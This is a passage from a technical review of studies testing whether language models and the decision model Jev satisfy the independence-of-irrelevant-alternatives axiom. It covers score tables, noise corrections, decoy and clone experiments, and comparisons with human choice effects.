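These conversions are exact only for a single comparison, but the published scores are averages over many. Suppose the log-odds change by 0 nats in one comparison and by 4 in another. The indices are 1 and 0.036, and their average, 0.518, converts to 1.05 nats, but the true average change is 2. Converting an average always underestimates the change in this way, because the index flattens out as changes get larger. The absolute value also discards the sign of $D$, so the index doesn't show whether the third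 portfolio shifted the odds toward the safer or the riskier of the other two.

### Results

| Model | Reflexivity | Transitivity | IIA index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.920 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.088 | 0.994 | 0.824 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.000 | 0.987 | 0.802 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.269 | 1.000 | 0.763 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.014 | 0.957 | 0.644 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.008 | 1.000 | 0.586 |
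| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.503 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.072 | 0.857 | 0.498 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.797 | 0.986 | 0.327 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.001 | 0.983 | 0.322 |
| GPT-4o | 0.009 | 1.000 | 0.301 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.000 | 0.968 | 0.122 |

Every model scored 1.000 on monotonicity and continuity. Completeness was above 0.9 for all but Llama 3.1 70B, which gave about a quarter of its probability to tokens other than the listed letters. Transitivity ranged from 0.857 to 1.000. (The paper's text gives 0.957 as the minimum, which overlooks Claude 4.5 Haiku in its own table.)

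Eleven of the twelve models score lower on reflexivity than on IIA, so Buchanan and Foster's table doesn't quite support their claim that IIA is the weakest axiom across the models. The contrast with monotonicity and transitivity is also less sharp than the scores suggest. Those two tests measure only which option is ahead, while the IIA index falls with any change in the odds, even one that leaves the favourite well ahead. The study's tables don't include a comparable score for IIA, which would be the share of comparisons in which the third portfolio doesn't reverse the preference.

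A third portfolio can greatly change the odds between two others, which is a large violation of IIA, without reversing their ranking if the original preference is strong. In the open-weight models, the log-odds averaged 6.1 nats when one portfolio was better on both counts and 1.8 nats when the researchers had matched the two to be about equally attractive. If a third portfolio moved the log-odds by 2.7 nats against the favourite, they would fall to 3.4 in the first case, and the favourite would still get 97% of the choices between the two. In the second case they would fall to −0.9, so the favourite's share would drop from 86% to 29% and the ranking would reverse.

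The researchers also estimated each model's attitude to risk. They assumed that a portfolio with return $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, both in percent, has the value $V=\mu-\beta(\mu^2+\sigma^2)$. A larger $\beta$ means more aversion to risk. Estimates of $\beta$ were positive for all twelve models, from about 0.003 to 0.011.

These estimates depend on the wording of the prompt. For Ministral 3, $\beta$ was 0.0114 with the main prompt and about 0.0043 with each of two alternatives. For a choice between a portfolio with a return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10% and one with a return of 8% and a standard deviation of 25%, the fitted formula ranks the safer portfolio higher under the main prompt and the riskier one higher under the other two. So irrelevant features of the prompt can change which portfolio the model prefers, as well as how strongly it prefers it.

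### Position bias or larger logits?

Buchanan and Foster observe that models with low IIA scores also tend to have low reflexivity scores, and they suggest that the same sensitivity to position causes both. Gemma 4 and Qwen 3 14B score near zero on reflexivity and have the two lowest IIA scores among the seven open-weight models. Across those seven, Spearman's rank correlation between the two scores is 0.75, where 1 means the same order and −1 the opposite order.

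Position bias is not a very convincing explanation, though. The correction for order already removes any constant advantage of one position from the IIA scores. The two measures also responded differently to changes in the prompt's wording. For Gemma 2, reflexivity was 0.80, 0.49 and 0.17 under the three wordings, but its IIA index stayed between 0.31 and 0.35. Ministral's reflexivity was 0.09, 0.72 and 0.29, while its IIA index stayed between 0.82 and 0.86. If the same sensitivity to position drove both scores, changes this large in one should have noticeably changed the other.

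Another explanation is the size of the logits. The researchers model the log-odds between two portfolios as the difference in their values $V$ multiplied by a scale $\kappa$, which they estimate for each language model. One percentage point of value changes the log-odds by $\kappa$, which is 1.48 nats for Gemma 4 and 0.039 nats for Llama 3.1 8B.

If the third portfolio disturbed both models' valuations by one percentage point, Gemma 4 would get an IIA index of 0.37 and Llama would get 0.98. For a disturbance of a given size, the index therefore falls as $\kappa$ grows. Among the seven open-weight models, the rank correlation between $\kappa$ and the IIA index is −0.96. The two orders are exact opposites except that Gemma 2 and Qwen 3 8B swap places. The reflexivity score has the same mathematical form, and its rank correlation with $\kappa$ is −0.86. A difference in scale could therefore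 produce much of the association that the researchers attribute to position.

Seven models are a small sample, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite doesn't fit either explanation. Its estimated $\kappa$ is 1.04 and its reflexivity is 0.000, yet it has the third-highest IIA index.

A fine-tuning experiment in the paper's appendix gives more direct evidence. Buchanan and Foster trained three copies of Llama 3.1 8B to value portfolios by the same formula, with target scales of 1, 2 and 4. Reflexivity was above 0.99 in all three. The IIA index was 0.948, 0.857 and 0.496 respectively, so the index can fall by almost half without noticeable position bias.

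Scale accounts for only part of this fall. If the third portfolio had changed the valuations equally in all three copies, the last two indices would have been about 0.90 and 0.80. The researchers suggest that a larger scale makes a model more sensitive to the exact content of each option, so that adding a portfolio changes how it values the other two. If they are right, the violation itself increases.

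### A scale-free measure

Dividing $|D|$ by $\kappa$ expresses the disturbance in percentage points of value, so models with different scales can be compared. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, similarly uses one number for how closely choices follow expected utility and keeps it separate from the beliefs and utilities. The separation matters because sampling temperature can raise a model's index without changing its logits. For example, if every comparison in Gemma 4 changed by 2.7 nats, sampling at a temperature of about 17 would raise its index to Llama's 0.92.

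The published averages allow only a rough calculation, because the result depends on how much $|D|$ varies between comparisons. The last two columns below give the average disturbance in percentage points, first assuming that $|D|$ is the same in every comparison, then assuming that it follows an exponential distribution, with many small changes and a few very large ones.

| Model | $\kappa$ | IIA index | Equal changes | Exponential changes |
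|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.482 | 0.122 | 1.8 | 6.8 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.632 | 0.322 | 2.6 | 4.9 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.311 | 0.644 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.249 | 0.327 | 6.5 | 12.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.162 | 0.763 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.098 | 0.824 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.039 | 0.920 | 4.2 | 4.2 |

With equal changes, Gemma 4 goes from the worst score to the best, and Llama 3.1 8B goes from the best to the second worst. With exponential changes, Gemma 4 is second worst again and Llama 3.1 8B is in the middle. The averages therefore don't settle the order, and anyone with the log-odds for each comparison could settle it by averaging $|D|/\kappa$ directly. Llama 3.1 8B loses its lead under both assumptions, however, and Gemma 2 has the largest disturbance under both. (The researchers also estimated $\kappa$ from randomly drawn pairs. Those estimates are up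 to 47% higher but leave the order in the equal-changes column the same.)

Systems whose temperature depends on the number of options need a further correction, because the changing temperature would violate IIA by itself. Khan, Tiwari and Kumar R (2026), in *Rigel-Ladon*, tested one such system, Laya, a small network that returns a probability for each listed option. They measured violations on the raw logits, before division by the temperature, and still rejected IIA. Comparing networks would also require dividing by each network's own scale.

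### Training the same network to satisfy the axiom

The fine-tuning experiment also suggests that a model's architecture alone does not determine its IIA index. Buchanan and Foster first trained Llama 3.1 8B only to match a target formula for valuing pairs of portfolios, with a few safeguards. With a target $\beta$ of 0.0045, the fine-tuned model had an IIA index of 0.587. They then added several penalties to the training objective, including one for any difference between a pair's log-odds in a two-portfolio prompt and in a three-portfolio prompt. The index rose to 0.800 on portfolios not seen in training, although $\kappa$ also rose slightly, from 0.66 to 0.72.

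For a second pair of models, with a target $\beta$ of 0.0001, the value rose from 0.355 to 0.948. Those later runs also used more data and longer training, so the penalties may not explain all of the improvement.

Dividing by $\kappa$ suggests that the version that scored 0.800 improved on the original model, even though the original had a better index, 0.920. If the changes were equal across comparisons, the disturbance fell from 4.2 percentage points in the original model to 0.56 in this version, and to 0.10 in the version with a $\beta$ of 0.0001. These models have the same architecture and the same softmax, and differ only in their trained weights. The training made transitivity slightly worse in the version with a $\beta$ of 0.0045, where 5 of 120 chains formed a cycle.

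### Sampling noise in the proprietary models

For the OpenAI and Anthropic models, the researchers asked each three-portfolio question 50 times, which gives a noisy estimate of the odds. If a model is indifferent between two portfolios and never picks the third, the estimated log-odds have a standard error of about 0.28 nats. The difference between two such estimates has a standard error of 0.4, so a model that satisfied IIA perfectly would average about 0.85 on the index. Averaging over swapped presentations reduces this error but doesn't remove it.

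Strong preferences cause a different problem. Suppose a model chooses A in 50 of 50 answers to one prompt and 49 of 50 to the other. The first result implies infinite odds, which researchers commonly avoid by adding half an answer to each side. The log-odds are then 4.6 and 3.5, so a single answer has changed them by 1.1 nats and lowered the index for that comparison to 0.49. Sampling can also hide a real change. If the true log-odds rise from 6 to 9 nats, both samples will probably contain only A, in which case the index will be 1.

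The scores of 0.301 to 0.586 for these four models are therefore not directly comparable with those of the open-weight models. They are low enough that noise around indifference alone is unlikely to explain them, but how much of each score is noise depends on how lopsided the choices were. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) corrects for this noise by running each option set twice and subtracting the variation between runs. The Gemini score doesn't have this problem, because it comes from reported probabilities.

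### How far the results extend

The IIA results are fairly stable across the three wordings of the prompt. Gemma 4 has the lowest index of the open-weight models under each wording, though it ranges from 0.12 to 0.28. Qwen 3 14B ranges from 0.32 to 0.48, and the other five models vary by less than 0.08. The two-portfolio prompt mentions two options and allows only A or B as an answer, so the three-portfolio prompt presumably differs in its instructions as well as its list of portfolios. For models that react to small changes in wording, some of the measured change may come from the instructions.

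All twelve were non-thinking models, which answer without first writing out their reasoning. Several were old by the time of the experiments in June 2026. For example, the GPT-4o version dates from August 2024, and Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 are from the same year.

The researchers asked four of the open-weight models to explain their reasoning before choosing, but they reported only position bias and the fitted values of $\kappa$ and $\beta$, not whether the choices satisfied IIA. The bias grew in all four models and changed direction in Qwen 3 8B. $\kappa$ also rose in all four, but by a smaller proportion. For Llama 3.1 8B, the bias was worth about 4.5 percentage points of value without reasoning and 14 with it. Explicit reasoning evidently doesn't make a model indifferent to presentation, but its effect on IIA is unknown.

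Outside finance, *Measuring the Machine* (2026) gave language models questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, and found that removing a rarely chosen answer often changed the odds among the others. In its example, a model asked how important family is might give "very important" 84% and "not very important" 7% when all the answers are listed. Removing "not at all important", which had very little probability, might change these to 75% and 15%. The odds between the two answers would fall from 12:1 to 5:1, a change of about 0.9 nats in log odds.

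## A preregistered test of a commercial decision model

Buchanan and Foster had to estimate the odds for most proprietary models by counting 50 answers, which made their scores noisy. Testing a model that reports its probabilities takes far fewer calls. In an October 2026 preprint, Rajput and colleagues tested one such model, the commercial system Jev, by asking it to label short texts and then adding labels to the list. They fixed their hypotheses, materials and analysis code before taking any measurements. Every kind of added label changed the odds between the correct label and its strongest rival by more than Jev's run-to-run variation.

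### What a System One model is

A *System One model* returns a probability for each listed answer in one forward pass, without writing out reasoning. The company TypeSafe AI introduced the name in September 2026 with its model Jev. The name alludes to the psychological distinction between fast, intuitive "System 1" and slow, deliberate "System 2" thinking. In an example from AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026), Jev estimates whether a customer is asking for a refund, and ordinary code checks whether the customer is eligible. Many developers have copied the idea, and *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) mentions a community index with more than 170 decision models.

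A program sends Jev a text and one or more questions. TypeSafe AI's *Introduction* describes three types of question. For a Choice question, Jev picks from a list of options; for a Score question, it rates the text on a scale; and for a Noul question, it gives the probability that a statement is true. A Choice question can have up to 255 options. In *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026) report that Jev picked the right option 89.5% of the time when a question had 151 options.

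The general formula for such models is the universal logit. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) defines them as a softmax over scores $z_j=g(s,q,o_j\mid O)$, where $s$ is the text, $q$ the question, $o_j$ the option and $O$ the whole list. If $g$ doesn't depend on $O$, the model must satisfy IIA. Outsiders can't check whether Jev's scores depend on $O$, because TypeSafe has not released the model's weights. The company's launch announcement, *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026), mentions "a new model architecture" but doesn't describe it.

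For labelling texts, the axiom is a sensible standard. Suppose exactly one label is correct, and the list gives no hint about which. An ideal classifier that learns the answer is on a shorter list divides each remaining probability by the same total, so the odds between any two labels stay the same. The red-bus objection returns only when two labels mean the same thing. (A list can also clarify where one label ends and the next begins, which would justify some change.)

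Jev could be well calibrated and still fail this standard. Deußer and colleagues found its Choice probabilities well calibrated, meaning that answers given a probability of 80%, for example, were correct about 80% of the time. But calibration is an average over many texts, so a longer list could raise the odds for some texts and lower them for others without affecting it.

### Texts, rivals and added options

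The texts came from three public datasets. Rajput and colleagues took 1,000 bank customers' messages from BANKING77, which has 77 categories, and 1,000 requests from CLINC150, which has 150. Another 500 texts from AG News, which has four news topics, served as a control.

The researchers first ran each text with the complete list of labels in two random orders. They called the correct label A and the wrong label with the highest average probability B. They rightly did not reuse this run as a measurement, since a label picked for its high probability in one run tends to get a lower one in the next.

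Suppose a customer writes that a new card hasn't come. A might be "card arrival" and B "card delivery estimate". The experiment compares the list {A, B} with a list that also contains one of five kinds of decoy, C:

- a *far* option from another subject, such as the news topic "sports"
- a *random* option from the same dataset
- a *near-A* option, the label in the dataset most similar to A
- a *near-B* option, the label most similar to B
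- a *clone*, which paraphrases B, such as "expected card delivery date"

A small language model measured the similarity between labels. The researchers dropped near options that a reviewer thought could also be correct.

Most of the analysis covers the 647 "contested" texts, in which A and B each got at least 5%. On the others, Jev usually gave one label such a large share that the odds were hard to measure.

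### Separating a shift from noise

Jev reports probabilities in steps of 0.01, and in a pilot run a third of them were exactly zero. To avoid infinite log-odds, the researchers added 0.005 to both probabilities:

$$L=\ln\frac{P(A)+0.005}{P(B)+0.005}$$

Probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30 give 0.84 nats, almost the same as without the adjustment. Probabilities of 1 and 0 give 5.3.

To cancel any preference for the first label on the list, each $L$ is the average of one call that lists A before B and one that lists B before A. In the main comparison, C comes last both times. The shift is then

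$$\Delta L=L(\{A,B,C\})-L(\{A,B\})$$

and a positive value means that C moved the odds towards the correct label.

Jev can also return different probabilities for identical calls, typically changing $L$ by about 0.1 nats. These fluctuations can look like violations of the axiom. For example, suppose a model satisfies IIA exactly, with true log-odds of 1 nat for both lists, but each reading is randomly 0.1 nats too high or too low. Half the time the two errors match and $\Delta L$ is 0; otherwise it is 0.2 or −0.2. The average size of $\Delta L$ is therefore 0.1 nats, and testing more texts would not bring it closer to zero.

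Rajput and colleagues dealt with this by running every option set twice. Let $n_2$ be the difference between the two readings for {A, B}, and $n_3$ the difference for {A, B, C}. The corrected value for one text is

$$y=\Delta L^2-\frac{n_3^2+n_2^2}{2}$$

The correction works because the variances of independent errors add. $\Delta L$ contains one error from each list, and each repeat difference contains two errors from the same list. Half the sum of the squared repeat differences therefore equals, on average, what the errors contribute to $\Delta L^2$. Subtracting it leaves, on average, the square of the true shift.

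The table applies this to the imaginary model and two variations of it. The fourth column shows a cruder correction, which subtracts the average size of the repeat differences from the average size of $\Delta L$.

| True shift | Error in each reading | Average size of ΔL | After subtracting average repeat difference | Square root of average $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 for both lists | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
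| 0 | 0.1 for two options, 0.2 for three | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 for both lists | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

If longer lists make the readings noisier, the cruder correction produces a false violation. The researchers saw this bias in simulated data, where the squared measure averaged zero.

The square root of the average $y$ is the root-mean-square (RMS) systematic shift. It gives extra weight to large shifts, so an RMS shift of 0.2 nats could come from a shift of 0.2 nats in every text, or from 0.8 nats in one text out of sixteen and none in the rest. It discards the direction of the shifts, so the researchers also report the average of $\Delta L$ with its sign.

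The method assumes that errors in different calls are independent, which would be false if Jev had gradually changed during the run. The researchers therefore shuffled all the experiments together and repeated the two-option calls at the end. The results of those calls changed by an average of −0.001 nats.

### The effect of one more option

| Added option | RMS shift, BANKING77 | RMS shift, CLINC150 | RMS shift, AG News | Average shift, C last | Average shift, C first |
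|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.17 | +0.05 | −0.01 |
| Random | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.24 | +0.03 | +0.05 |
| Near A | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.24 | +0.01 | +0.10 |
| Near B | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.25 | +0.10 | +0.18 |
| Clone of B | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.56 | +0.36 | +0.57 |

The last two columns combine BANKING77 and CLINC150. In those two datasets, all ten RMS shifts were statistically significant, ranging from 0.20 to 0.52 nats, compared with RMS noise of 0.15 to 0.17. Even an option from another subject moved the log-odds by 0.20 to 0.23 nats, although it got at most 0.1% of the probability.

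Jev gives probabilities in coarse steps, but rounding can't be the main cause of these shifts. When B has a probability of 5%, a single step of 0.01 changes the log-odds by about 0.2 nats, and repeated calls wouldn't reveal the error if rounding always went the same way. The researchers also ran the analysis on only the texts where B had a probability of at least 10%. For those texts, a step changes the log-odds by about half as much, yet the shifts were still 0.21 to 0.30 nats for the first four kinds of option and 0.61 nats for the clone.

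An option similar to B took probability mostly from B, which moved the odds towards the correct label. An option similar to A did not clearly move the odds the other way when it was listed last. C had larger effects at the top of the list, whether it was a similar option or the clone. The main comparison put C last, so it understates the effects a user would see with the options in arbitrary order.

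The wording of the labels does not cause the shifts. For 200 texts, the researchers gave the options neutral names such as "Option 37" and moved the label text into a description field, and the shifts were at least as large as before.

Most of these changes were too small to affect Jev's answer. In BANKING77, adding a far, random or near option changed the top answer in 5 to 6% of texts, and adding a clone changed it in 15%. Repeating an identical call changed it in about 1%. Accuracy was 85.5% with two options and between 85.3% and 86.1% with three. The shifts matter more for a program that uses the probabilities. A shift of 0.3 nats turns a probability of 70% into 63% or 76%, so if a program sends every case below 70% to a human reviewer, adding a label would change which cases it sends.

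### Longer lists

The second experiment extended the list to 255 options, the most that Jev accepts. One version used unrelated labels, and the other used labels from the same dataset until those ran out.

| Options | RMS shift, unrelated | RMS shift, same dataset | Accuracy, unrelated | Accuracy, same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 85.2% | 85.5% |
| 16 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 85.2% | 85.6% |
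| 64 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 84.0% | 85.9% |
| 128 | 0.96 | 0.69 | 83.0% | 84.9% |
| 255 | 1.02 | 0.80 | 81.4% | 83.9% |

The shift grew each time the list doubled in length, while the noise barely increased. A shift of 1 nat would lower a probability of 70% to 46% or raise it to 86%.

Surprisingly, unrelated labels did more harm than related ones, even though they should be the easiest to rule out. With 255 options, they shifted the log-odds against the correct label by an average of 0.31 nats, although all 253 unrelated labels together received only 6.8% of the probability. Adding irrelevant labels to a list "just in case" is therefore harmful.

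### Separate questions in one call

TypeSafe promises in its documentation that Jev evaluates each question in isolation. The researchers tested this by sending the two-option question together with up to 128 yes/no questions, some about A or B. The average probability of A changed by less than 0.0006 in all nine versions of the test.

This result also makes the shifts in the other experiments more credible. The extra questions made the call longer and more complicated, as extra options do, but had no measurable effect. The shifts in the odds between two labels therefore seem to come from the other options in the same question, not from the amount of text in the call.

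### The clone test

The clone helps identify the kind of violation, because two theories of choice predict different effects from adding it. In Luce's model, adding a paraphrase as strong as B greatly lowers A's probability, just as adding the red bus lowers the car's.

*Elimination by aspects*, which the psychologist Amos Tversky proposed in 1972, predicts that A loses no share when an exact copy of B is added. In his theory, a chooser picks one feature, with more important features more likely to be picked, and eliminates every option that lacks it. The chooser repeats this until one option is left. Because B and its copy have the same features, any feature that eliminates one also eliminates the other. A is therefore chosen with the same probability as before, and B and its copy split B's old share.

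On the 547 contested texts in this test, A had an average probability of 0.656 before the paraphrase arrived.

| | Before | Luce, equally strong clone | Elimination by aspects, exact copy | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, the correct label | 0.656 | 0.49 | 0.656 | 0.640 |
| B, its rival | 0.344 | 0.26 | 0.172 | 0.236 |
| Paraphrase of B | | 0.26 | 0.172 | 0.124 |

A kept nearly all its probability, as elimination by aspects predicts, but the paraphrase got only about a third of its combined share with B, where the theory predicts half. The log-odds of A over B rose by 0.365 nats. Luce's model predicts no change, and elimination by aspects predicts a rise of ln 2, or 0.693.

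Luce's model would fail even if the paraphrase were weaker than the original, B. The observed shares suggest the paraphrase was about half as strong. At that strength, Luce's formula gives A a share of about 0.56, still well below 0.640.

The case against elimination by aspects is less conclusive, because a paraphrase is not an exact copy. The theory reproduces the observed averages if A's features have a total weight of 0.656, the features shared by B and the paraphrase 0.296, those found only in B 0.048, and those found only in the paraphrase 0.025. This isn't much evidence for the theory, since the weights could be chosen freely to fit the averages, but the test rules out only the version in which the paraphrase is an exact duplicate. Results also varied considerably between texts, and in a quarter of them Jev gave the paraphrase a higher probability than the original wording.

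### Two models for comparison

Rajput and colleagues ran the same tests on two smaller baseline models. Kev-4B, an open System One model by Jared Palmer, scores each option separately and then normalises the scores. Qwen3.5-4B-Base is a general language model. Its prompt lists all the options, and the researchers recorded the probability that the model would write each option's name next. *Jeva* (2026) lists Kev-4B as a decision model built on Qwen3.5-4B, so the two baselines are closely related.

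| | Kev-4B | Jev | Prompt readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMS shift from one added option | 0.01–0.03 | 0.20–0.56 | 0.70–1.10 |
| Average shift in log-odds of A to B from a clone | +0.005 | +0.37 | −0.01 |
| Accuracy, 2 options | 74.7% | 72.9% | 54.9% |
| Accuracy, 255 options, unrelated | 57.8% | 62.7% | 49.7% |
| Accuracy, 255 options, same dataset | 59.2% | 67.8% | 51.0% |

(The accuracy figures are lower than the earlier ones because they cover only contested texts.)

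Kev-4B's tiny remaining shifts may come from the measure $L$, which adds 0.005 to both probabilities. If A and B start at 0.90 and 0.10 and an added option takes a third of the probability, leaving them at 0.60 and 0.067, their odds are unchanged. $L$ still falls by 0.02 nats because of the added 0.005.

The prompt readout violated the axiom most. Its shifts for the clone were large in individual texts but went in both directions, so their average was almost zero. The average alone would look like support for Luce's model, and only the RMS measure shows the large shifts.

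Both baselines come from the same family of language models and normalise scores into probabilities. They differ in whether the input includes the list of options when the model scores each one. The comparison doesn't isolate this difference, because Kev-4B also had extra training. That training may explain its higher accuracy, but its stable odds follow from scoring the options separately.

Kev-4B had the highest accuracy with two options, but its accuracy fell more than Jev's as the list grew. The researchers attribute this to Kev-4B giving every added option its own share of the probability. That explanation is incomplete, because accuracy depends only on which option ranks first. With fixed scores, the correct option ranks first only if it beats each of the other 254 in a direct comparison, so a single overrated label can cause an error. A model that considers the whole list can lower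 that label's score. Violating IIA may therefore have helped Jev choose correctly from long lists.

### Asking about each option separately

Since Jev's questions don't affect one another, a user can restore IIA by asking a separate yes/no question about each option. In tests with up to 128 options, the log ratio of the yes-probabilities for options A and B changed by no more than 0.02 nats (RMS), whatever other options were on the list.

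But choosing the option with the highest yes-probability was 8.7 percentage points less accurate than using Jev's answer to the Choice question. With 128 options, its accuracy was 69.3%, compared with 84.9% for the Choice question. Ties explain little of this gap, since they affected the top answer in only 3.9% of calls.

The study doesn't establish why accuracy fell. One plausible reason is that "card arrival" and "card delivery estimate" are easier to tell apart when both are visible. Another is that yes-probabilities may not be comparable between labels. Deußer and colleagues found that Jev's yes/no answers often needed a tuned cut-off instead of 50%. If the right cut-off differs from label to label, picking the highest raw probability favours labels whose yes-probabilities tend to be too high.

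Rajput and colleagues recommend Choice questions for picking an answer and yes/no questions for scores that users can compare across lists. They also suggest averaging Jev's Choice answers over random subsets of the options, but they haven't tested whether averaging would preserve accuracy.

### What the behaviour reveals about Jev's design

The results rule out the simplest design, in which a softmax at constant temperature turns each option's fixed score into a probability. They also make two other designs unlikely. An average over several choosers can violate IIA even if each chooser satisfies it, as with the reasoning paths earlier, and so can fixed utilities with normal noise. But in both designs, adding an option never raises the probability of another. If "sports" takes 0.1%, a rival with 5% falls to 4.9% at worst, which changes the log-odds by about 0.02 nats. The measured shift was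 ten times as large. Probability must therefore have moved between A and B, which means the added option changed how Jev weighed them.

A model could produce this effect without comparing options if its temperature depended on the number of options. Laya, the open System One model that Khan and colleagues tested, has such temperatures. But a change of temperature multiplies the log-odds by the same factor whatever the third option is, and in Jev a clone of B had a far larger effect than an option similar to A. Temperature could therefore explain at most part of the shifts. It would fit the small shifts from unrelated options, which appeared only where A was already ahead.

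Rajput and colleagues conclude that Jev probably encodes the options of a question jointly, but they call this an inference from behaviour. Hume (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Jev’s Architecture Unmasked*, published on a personal blog, after making 10,000 calls. He had no access to the model's internals either, so his result isn't direct confirmation. The options could interact throughout the network or only in a small component near the end, and these tests can't distinguish between the two.

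In Laya's published design, the network turns each option into an internal vector, then two further layers let these vectors influence one another before the model scores them. In a version that Khan and colleagues fine-tuned, each doubling of the list raised the log-odds of the correct label over a fixed rival by 0.80 to 2.07 nats. That version divides its scores by a constant temperature of 5, so the shift in the final log-odds is 0.16 to 0.41 nats. These shifts favoured the correct label, whereas long lists of unrelated labels moved Jev's odds against it, so knowing that options interact doesn't tell us which way the odds will move.

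They also asked Laya about each pair of options separately and combined the results as IIA requires. The combined answers were within 4.7 points of the full-list answers in accuracy, but the probabilities of the correct label differed by 9 to 23 points on average. As with Jev, IIA predicted the model's answers much better than its probabilities.

### Limits of the study

The results apply only to Jev 1.13.0, and *OmniDecisionBench* (2026) already tests version 1.14. All the tasks were text classification with short label names, and longer descriptions of the options might make the odds more stable. The shifts were measurable only in contested texts, about a quarter of the total, so the study provides little evidence about cases where Jev is confident.

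No human checked the materials. The language model Claude wrote the paraphrases with the researchers and reviewed a sample of 300 near options, judging four to be plausible correct answers. At that rate, about 15 such options may remain among the contested texts, too few to account for the main result. Claude also helped with the study design and the analysis code, and a separate instance of it recomputed the headline numbers. The main run cost $6.79, so repeating it on a newer version of the decision model would be cheap, but the preregistration, test items and raw responses are available only on request from the researchers.

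## Decoy and compromise effects in language models

People violate IIA too, and consumer researchers have known since the 1980s which way an added option tends to shift the odds between the existing ones. If language models picked up these habits from human text, an added option should shift their choices the same way. The evidence for this is weak. Some older models showed one of the human effects, but another model showed the reverse of that effect. When researchers gave the same newly written questions to people and to language models imitating them, the people showed only one effect, and the models did not reproduce it.

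### Attraction, compromise and similarity

Suppose a shop sells printer A for $100, with a quality rating of 60, and printer B for $200, with a rating of 80. Customers split evenly between them. Each later row of the table adds one more printer, with invented shares that illustrate how people typically respond.

| Added printer | Effect | A | B | Added printer's share | Odds, B to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
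| None | | 50% | 50% | | 1 |
| $220, rated 75 | Attraction | 40% | 57% | 3% | 1.43 |
| $300, rated 90 | Compromise | 30% | 45% | 25% | 1.5 |
| $205, rated 81 | Similarity | 48% | 26% | 26% | 0.54 |

In the *attraction effect*, the decoy is plainly worse than one original option, the target, but not plainly worse than the other, its rival. The $220 printer costs more than B and prints worse, but it prints better than A. Hardly anyone buys it, yet B gains customers. In the *compromise effect*, adding the $300 printer makes B the middle option, and B's share of customers rises relative to A's. In the *similarity effect*, the new printer is a close substitute for B and takes customers mostly from B, much as Jev took probability from the wrong label when Rajput and colleagues added a label similar to it.

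All three effects violate IIA, because the odds of B to A change. The attraction effect also violates *regularity*, the rule that adding an option can't raise the probability of any option already there, because B's share rises from 50% to 57%. The similarity effect is compatible with regularity, since both A and B lose customers. The compromise effect can violate regularity, but only if B's share rises above 50%. In the table, B gains relative to A but its share falls to 45%, so regularity holds.

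Many models of choice that violate IIA still satisfy regularity. *Associative Networks in Decision Making* (2026) notes that random utility models, in which a chooser takes whichever option has the highest utility on that occasion, rule out the attraction effect. A new option can win an occasion itself, but it can't make an existing option win an occasion it would otherwise have lost. Averaging over reasoning paths with fixed strengths also rules out the attraction effect, though it can produce a similarity effect.

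The attraction and compromise effects need not share a cause. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) studies a rule that scores options by their rank on each attribute, and proves that it can produce the attraction effect but not the compromise effect. A simple version gives two points for first place among three options, one for second and none for third. With the $220 decoy, B comes second on price and first on quality, for three points against A's two. With the $300 printer, B comes second on both and gets two points, the same as each of the others. Giving one attribute more weight puts one of the extreme printers ahead of B.

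Some researchers define the compromise effect as the middle option becoming the most popular of the three. That alone doesn't violate IIA. If B had already beaten A by 60% to 40% with only those two on offer, the 45%, 30% and 25% in the table would be consistent with IIA. A test therefore also needs the two-option shares.

### Attraction effects in older models

*Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (Valkanova, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as recruiters and found a significant attraction effect in both. The decoy candidate's gender, though irrelevant, strengthened the effect.

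He and Liu (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of LLM Personality on Cognitive Bias Manifestation*, found a less uniform pattern in four models. They used GPT-4 to generate 4,585 scenarios for four biases, 1,000 to 1,300 per bias, with choices between phones, job candidates, holidays and careers. In the phone scenarios, phone A has more memory and phone B has a longer battery life, at the same price. The decoy, phone C, is meant to be a worse version of A. The table gives the results without any personality instructions. The rival's shares are calculated by subtraction, assuming that every answer was one of the listed letters.

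| Model | Target, without and with decoy | Rival, without and with decoy | Decoy | Change in target's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 33.5%, 37.1% | 66.5%, 56.7% | 6.2% | +3.6 points |
| GPT-4o mini | 58.9%, 20.4% | 41.1%, 79.6% | 0% | −38.5 points |
| Llama 3 70B | 30.0%, 42.8% | 70.0%, 57.2% | 0% | +12.8 points |
| Llama 3 8B | 48.7%, 59.0% | 51.3%, 39.9% | 1.1% | +10.3 points |

The largest effect, in GPT-4o mini, is the reverse of the human one. It also violates regularity, because the rival's share nearly doubles. The smallest effect, in GPT-4o, may be due to chance. The standard error would be about 2 points with 1,000 independent scenarios per condition, but scenarios built from a few templates aren't really independent, so the actual error is probably larger.

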